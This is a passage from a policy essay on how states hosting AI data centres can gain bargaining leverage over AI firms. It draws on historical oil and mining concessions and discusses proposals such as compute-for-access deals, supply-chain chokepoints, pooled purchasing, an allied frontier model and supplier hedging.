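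Yew and colleagues also explain why some oil states depended on foreign experts after nationalising the industry. The companies had trained local people mostly to operate particular machines, and kept engineering and research elsewhere. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and much of its training elsewhere also centres on its own products. Its software for building models is open source, but running it commercially requires a licence that starts at $4,500 a year for each chip. That would be $36 million a year at the list price for the 8,000 chips planned for the first stage of Stargate UK. Skills tied to one supplier's products raise what a host can earn alone only while that supplier keeps selling to it.

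The evidence comes largely from what the companies publish, including Nvidia's blog posts on sovereign AI up to December 2025, rather than from the contracts. It is therefore a better guide to how companies describe these deals than to who holds power in them.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Oil companies came for a resource in the host's ground, so the host was the seller. AI companies present themselves as the sellers of a product that they say any country can have. Yew and colleagues reply that this can hide what the companies take in return, such as data, electricity and land.

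Their reply is fair, but the difference affects leverage more than they acknowledge. When Libya cut oil production, it hurt drivers in Europe. A government that ends its contract with an AI firm first hurts its own ministries, companies and citizens, while the firm loses one customer among many. In this respect AI services resemble Jamaica's telephones more than Libya's oil, and Jamaica gained leverage only when other suppliers could reach its customers.

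The oil comparison fits best where the AI firm comes to take something from the host. A data centre that uses a host's scarce electricity to serve foreign users is close to an oil well, since a stoppage would hurt people abroad as well as in the host country. Ukraine's war footage is also close to oil, as long as the war keeps producing more. A state that hosts such a data centre and relies on the firm's models for public services has leverage over the firm but also depends on it. If the state threatens to cut off the electricity, the firm can threaten to withdraw its models.

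## Proposals for gaining and keeping leverage

A host state's best chance to bargain is before it connects a data centre to the grid. Writers on AI policy have proposed what it should ask for then, and how states without scarce electricity to offer could still gain some leverage.

### Data centres in exchange for model access

Anton Leicht proposes a deal he calls compute-for-access, in which the host offers an AI firm a site with power and the firm guarantees in writing that any model it sells to American businesses will also be on sale in the host country. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country able to deliver a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get such a guarantee.

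Evidence on the value of speed supports him. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and estimates that a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million over its life. It also estimates that a project takes 22 months to start operating in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. At the American rate, a German government that cut eighteen months would save a developer about $800 million, but Germany would then only match the United States, and speed gives a host leverage only if the firm's other sites are slower.

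Leicht advises host states to negotiate with the firms rather than with Washington. Britain's 2025 technology agreement with the United States stalled after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A firm with chips in the host country also has its own reason to lobby against American restrictions. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that companies are building AI data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide.

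Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise prices, ration services when compute is short, or cut the country off. Ordinary business subscriptions offer little protection against any of these. Neither Leicht nor Chatham House drafts full clauses, but their advice implies something like the following.

| What the contract must settle | Wording that gives the host little | Wording it could enforce |
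|---|---|---|
| Which models | Access to a named product | Every model the firm sells to American businesses, including later ones |
| How soon | When available | The day of the American release, or a fixed number of days later |
| How much use, at what price | Priority treatment | A fixed share of the site's capacity, at no more than the American price |
| What happens if the home state forbids supply | The firm owes nothing | The firm pays a set sum for each day, or gives the host the use of some chips |

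A tenth of a gigawatt site would be 100 megawatts, as much as the whole first phase that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya.

The last row matters most. Commercial contracts usually excuse a party whose government forbids it to perform, which leaves the host with the whole risk of an American order. If the firm has to pay anyway, it will want better terms at the start, but it will also have a reason to argue with Washington. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, suggests a harsher penalty, which is for the host to stop supplying power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so stopping a gigawatt site could cost the firm about $2 billion. The host would lose income too, which makes a daily payment the more believable threat.

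Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Washington will override any such contract when the models matter most. Leicht replied that the guarantee promises only equal treatment with American customers, and that the June 2026 order had by then taken Anthropic's Fable 5 away from everyone. He thinks access to restricted models such as Mythos depends instead on firms and agencies meeting American security standards, including on their ties to China. Limiting the guarantee in this way was sensible, because a week later Washington restored American institutions' access to Mythos 5 while foreigners still had to wait.

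As of June, Leicht knew of no deal with a guarantee of this kind. He thinks the UAE could not have asked for one, since it already struggled to get the chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes the same deal as alignment with a superpower "from a position of strength" and says the UAE gained access to advanced models. OpenAI's written promise about ChatGPT was too vague to support that reading.

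Host states could bargain with specialised industry instead of data centres. Leicht gives the example of a highly automated robot factory that tries out a model's designs and sends back sensor data on the results. As with Ukraine's drone footage, the AI firm would keep needing new data. Leicht also wants governments to screen foreign purchases of such factories, because owners may sell before they understand what they have. Chatham House cites the sale of DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million, as a warning.

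### Chokepoints in the supply chain

A chokepoint is a stage of production that other countries cannot easily replace. The standard example is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* concludes that the United States does not control the most important lever in the contest over AI. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that allies stop sending chips to the United States and turn to China if Washington denies them the models their security requires.

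Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests how much leverage ASML has given the Dutch government. Dylan, who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their governments' negotiations from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China.

Some evidence suggests the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, and a US official called this a "down payment" on a deal. The Dutch controls came only in June 2023, and ASML kept shipping machines under licence for months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

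But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch withdrew licences soon after the Americans learned how many machines ASML was shipping. Washington could also have acted alone at any time through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The former officials said they held back mainly to protect their alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

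ASML's machines contain a light source built in San Diego, so the rule covers nearly all of them. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls or face a wider version of the rule. The Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill.

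Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a state leverage only if the stronger power has no easy substitute and would lose more than the smaller state, and if the smaller state can withstand retaliation for long enough. The oil cases support the last condition, since Libya had savings to live on and Iran did not. American retaliation against the Netherlands could extend to finance or security, where the Dutch have far less to threaten in return.

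Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, offers a partial answer, which he calls a coercion shield. Several states would jointly threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, materials and perhaps memory chips. They would ask only that the United States keep selling them chips. They would direct the threat at Nvidia as well as the US government, since Nvidia depends on those supplies and has influence in Washington. Asking for little makes sense, because it helped Libya in 1970. But Leicht considers the plan very risky, since it would use up the allies' best leverage on a single aim. Brookings advises against presenting these supplies as instruments of pressure. The Dutch experience supports that advice as long as each government acts alone.

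### Buying and bargaining together

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their public purchases. Each government would commit a fixed share of its spending in areas such as telecommunications and defence, and open those contracts to the others' suppliers. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money in the EU's current tender for AI "gigafactories", its planned large computing centres. Companies can also borrow against firm orders, as Airbus did in its early years. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for.

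Pooled orders would build alternatives to American suppliers over several years. Chatham House also recommends common purchasing standards to bargain directly with AI firms, but Leicht doubts that buyers have much power over them. A software company can serve another customer at almost no cost, whereas an AI firm that is short of chips has to take capacity from someone else. While that shortage lasts, a group of states will get further by offering data centres than by threatening not to buy.

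The group also has to keep its members. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that the EU, Japan and South Korea have joined. Under the draft, which Washington may never have sent, governments cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not name China, so it could apply to a European and Asian purchasing group.

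Saudi Arabia and Kuwait increased their output when Iran's oil was under boycott, and gained from Iran's loss. OPEC's common tax rate of December 1970 held because the market was tight and no member had to give up sales to support it. In AI, the EU already acts as a single body for 27 countries, yet it got access to Mythos months after Britain.

### An allied frontier model

If no deal with an American firm is safe, states could build a frontier model themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed a partnership of mid-sized economies to do this. Leicht's *Moonshot* estimates that one would cost $500 billion over four years, which is about the sum of its itemized costs.

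| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Three million advanced chips in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Compensation to voters, regions and industries affected by the project | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute and taking over state supercomputers at the start | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents, until the project has its own | 3 |
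| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht admits that these are guesses. For example, his estimate of $10 billion for 150 senior researchers is two to three times what his own pay figures imply, though that hardly affects the total.

He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably prefer their own arrangements with Washington. Members would pay most of their contribution upfront and could not withdraw it, because the United States would try to buy some of them off.

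The strongest objection is that more than half the money would buy chips whose export Washington can block. Leicht's answer is the coercion shield and the hope that Americans won't take the project seriously until it has its chips. He doubts the project will happen. In the interview, which Reed (2026) dates to 19 June 2026, he said each six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, which would bring it to about $600 billion by December.

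guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing. The cheaper option is a model that stays a few months behind the frontier. Leicht rejects this as a matter of strategy. If Washington locks up the best models, he argues, second place doesn't help, and if it doesn't, a state can simply import them.

Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* defends the cheaper option with the example of South Korean steel. The World Bank concluded in 1969 that the country had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 it was calling POSCO, the new Korean producer, the most efficient in the world. Steel is too favorable a comparison for AI projects, because the best steelmakers were improving far more slowly than AI models are. The post's better argument is that access can vary in price, speed and quantity, so a usable fallback helps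 a state even if nobody ever cuts it off. A state-backed model would limit what a firm can charge for its lead, as open-weight models already do, but without the risk that its publisher stops releasing it for commercial reasons.

### Several suppliers and a way out

A state can also avoid relying on any one supplier, which Chatham House calls hedging. A government that hedges buys from several suppliers, requires their systems to work together, and sets aside money and arranges standby agreements so that it can switch quickly. It keeps its own systems only for a few critical uses such as defence. Leicht recommends that governments own the software that connects a model to their files and procedures, so that they can replace the model without rebuilding everything else.

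If moving a ministry to another supplier costs $50 million, its present supplier can overcharge it by almost that much in total before moving becomes cheaper than staying. Common standards that cut the cost of moving to $10 million would also cut the possible overcharge to about $10 million, so the ministry would benefit even if it never moved.

ORF Middle East argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work and cost a fraction of what American models do. *Against Comparative Advantage* replies that states cannot count on them. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, has kept the latest two models in its Qwen series closed, and nobody can yet rule out hidden instructions in a model's parameters. Governments are also least willing to use a Chinese model where having the newest one matters most, such as in defence. These objections are strong for such uses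 but weak for routine ones such as tax administration. Chatham House adds that running several systems takes skilled staff and may make Washington, Beijing and Brussels all suspicious.

This proposal has the most support from the cases. Jamaica gained leverage over Cable and Wireless when other companies could carry its calls. The EU's cybersecurity agency could use an OpenAI model while it waited for Anthropic's, and Kenya could refuse Microsoft's guarantee because other cloud companies were interested. Having two American suppliers protects a state from an order like the one in June, which covered only Anthropic's models, but would not protect it from an order that covered all American firms.

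### Getting the first contract right

The host states Vernon described could reopen a deal with little legal risk. Karl Sauvant and Louis Wells, who study foreign investment, argue that treaties and arbitration have since made reopening a deal so difficult that a host must get the first terms right. Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959. By the end of 2016 governments had concluded 3,324 investment treaties, according to *Emerging markets and the international investment law and policy regime* (2018).

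A typical investment treaty lets a foreign investor take the host state to an international tribunal instead of the host's courts. If the investor wins, it can ask courts in other countries to enforce the award against the state's commercial property there. Individual contracts often provide for arbitration too, and *Beyond Boilerplate* (Mehranvar and Brauch, 2026) proposes public-interest safeguards for those clauses.

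The first section's worked example shows how the risk of a tribunal award can deter a host from seizing a project. A host that could earn 25 a year alone stands to gain 325 by seizing the project and 300 by keeping a deal that pays it 30 a year. The firm's own profit of 30 a year is also worth 300. Even a one-in-ten chance of a tribunal ordering the host to pay that sum reduces the value of seizure to 295, so the host keeps the deal. In Chile, Kennecott settled for less than a third of what Edwards thinks its shares were worth. On that estimate, a tribunal award at market value would have cost Chile at least three times as much.

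Poor states sign these treaties because they compete with one another. Guzmán, in *Explaining The Popularity of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, argues that a treaty helps each country attract investment at its neighbours' expense, but that the treaties harm developing countries as a group. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal extend this argument in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*.

In a hypothetical example, a firm will open one mine in either of two similar countries. The host would earn 30 a year from the mine with a treaty and 40 without one, because without a treaty it could raise its demands later.

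| | The other country signs | The other country does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| This country signs | Even chance of 30, worth 15 | Gets the mine, worth 30 |
| This country does not sign | Gets nothing | Even chance of 40, worth 20 |

Signing a treaty is better for each country whatever the other does, so both sign and expect 15 instead of 20. This argument assumes that the firm would open the mine even without a treaty. If the firm expects the host to take all its profit later, it will not build, and a treaty then creates an investment that both sides want. Governments that compete for data centres may be in a similar position to the two countries, since each can win a site by giving up more of its power to change the terms. The treaties are also one-sided, because they protect a firm's buildings from the host but not the host's supply of models from the firm.

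Sauvant and Wells's advice is hard to follow because a host usually knows least about the business when it signs. Clauses that reopen the terms on a set date reduce this problem. The host can then ask for more without breaking the contract, so the firm has no claim to take to a tribunal. Botswana used its licence renewals this way for decades.

A host state has more leverage over a data centre if the review falls soon after new chips arrive than if it falls just before chips are replaced, when the operator can leave at little cost. Moving newly installed chips would cost a gigawatt site up to $12 billion in lost revenue over six months, at Phillips-Robins and colleagues' rates. A firm will foresee this and refuse an open-ended review, so the clause should list in advance what the host may ask for, such as newer models or a larger share of capacity.

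A contract review also lets the firm ask for more. In Guasch's study of Latin American concessions, operators made most of the requests to renegotiate and usually gained from them. An expiry date partly avoids this, because the host can then offer the site to someone else, but lenders prefer long contracts and will charge more to finance a short one.

Staged permits suit a host that doubts the firm's promises. The host approves one phase at a time, and approves the next only if the firm has delivered the models it owed. Staging would also have limited Kenya's risk, since the investors wanted state guarantees for the full expansion before they had built anything. Staging works only while the firm wants the next phase. Firms can also use it, as Imperial Oil did at Cold Lake. Washington already uses it on the UAE, through the April 2027 deadline for G42.
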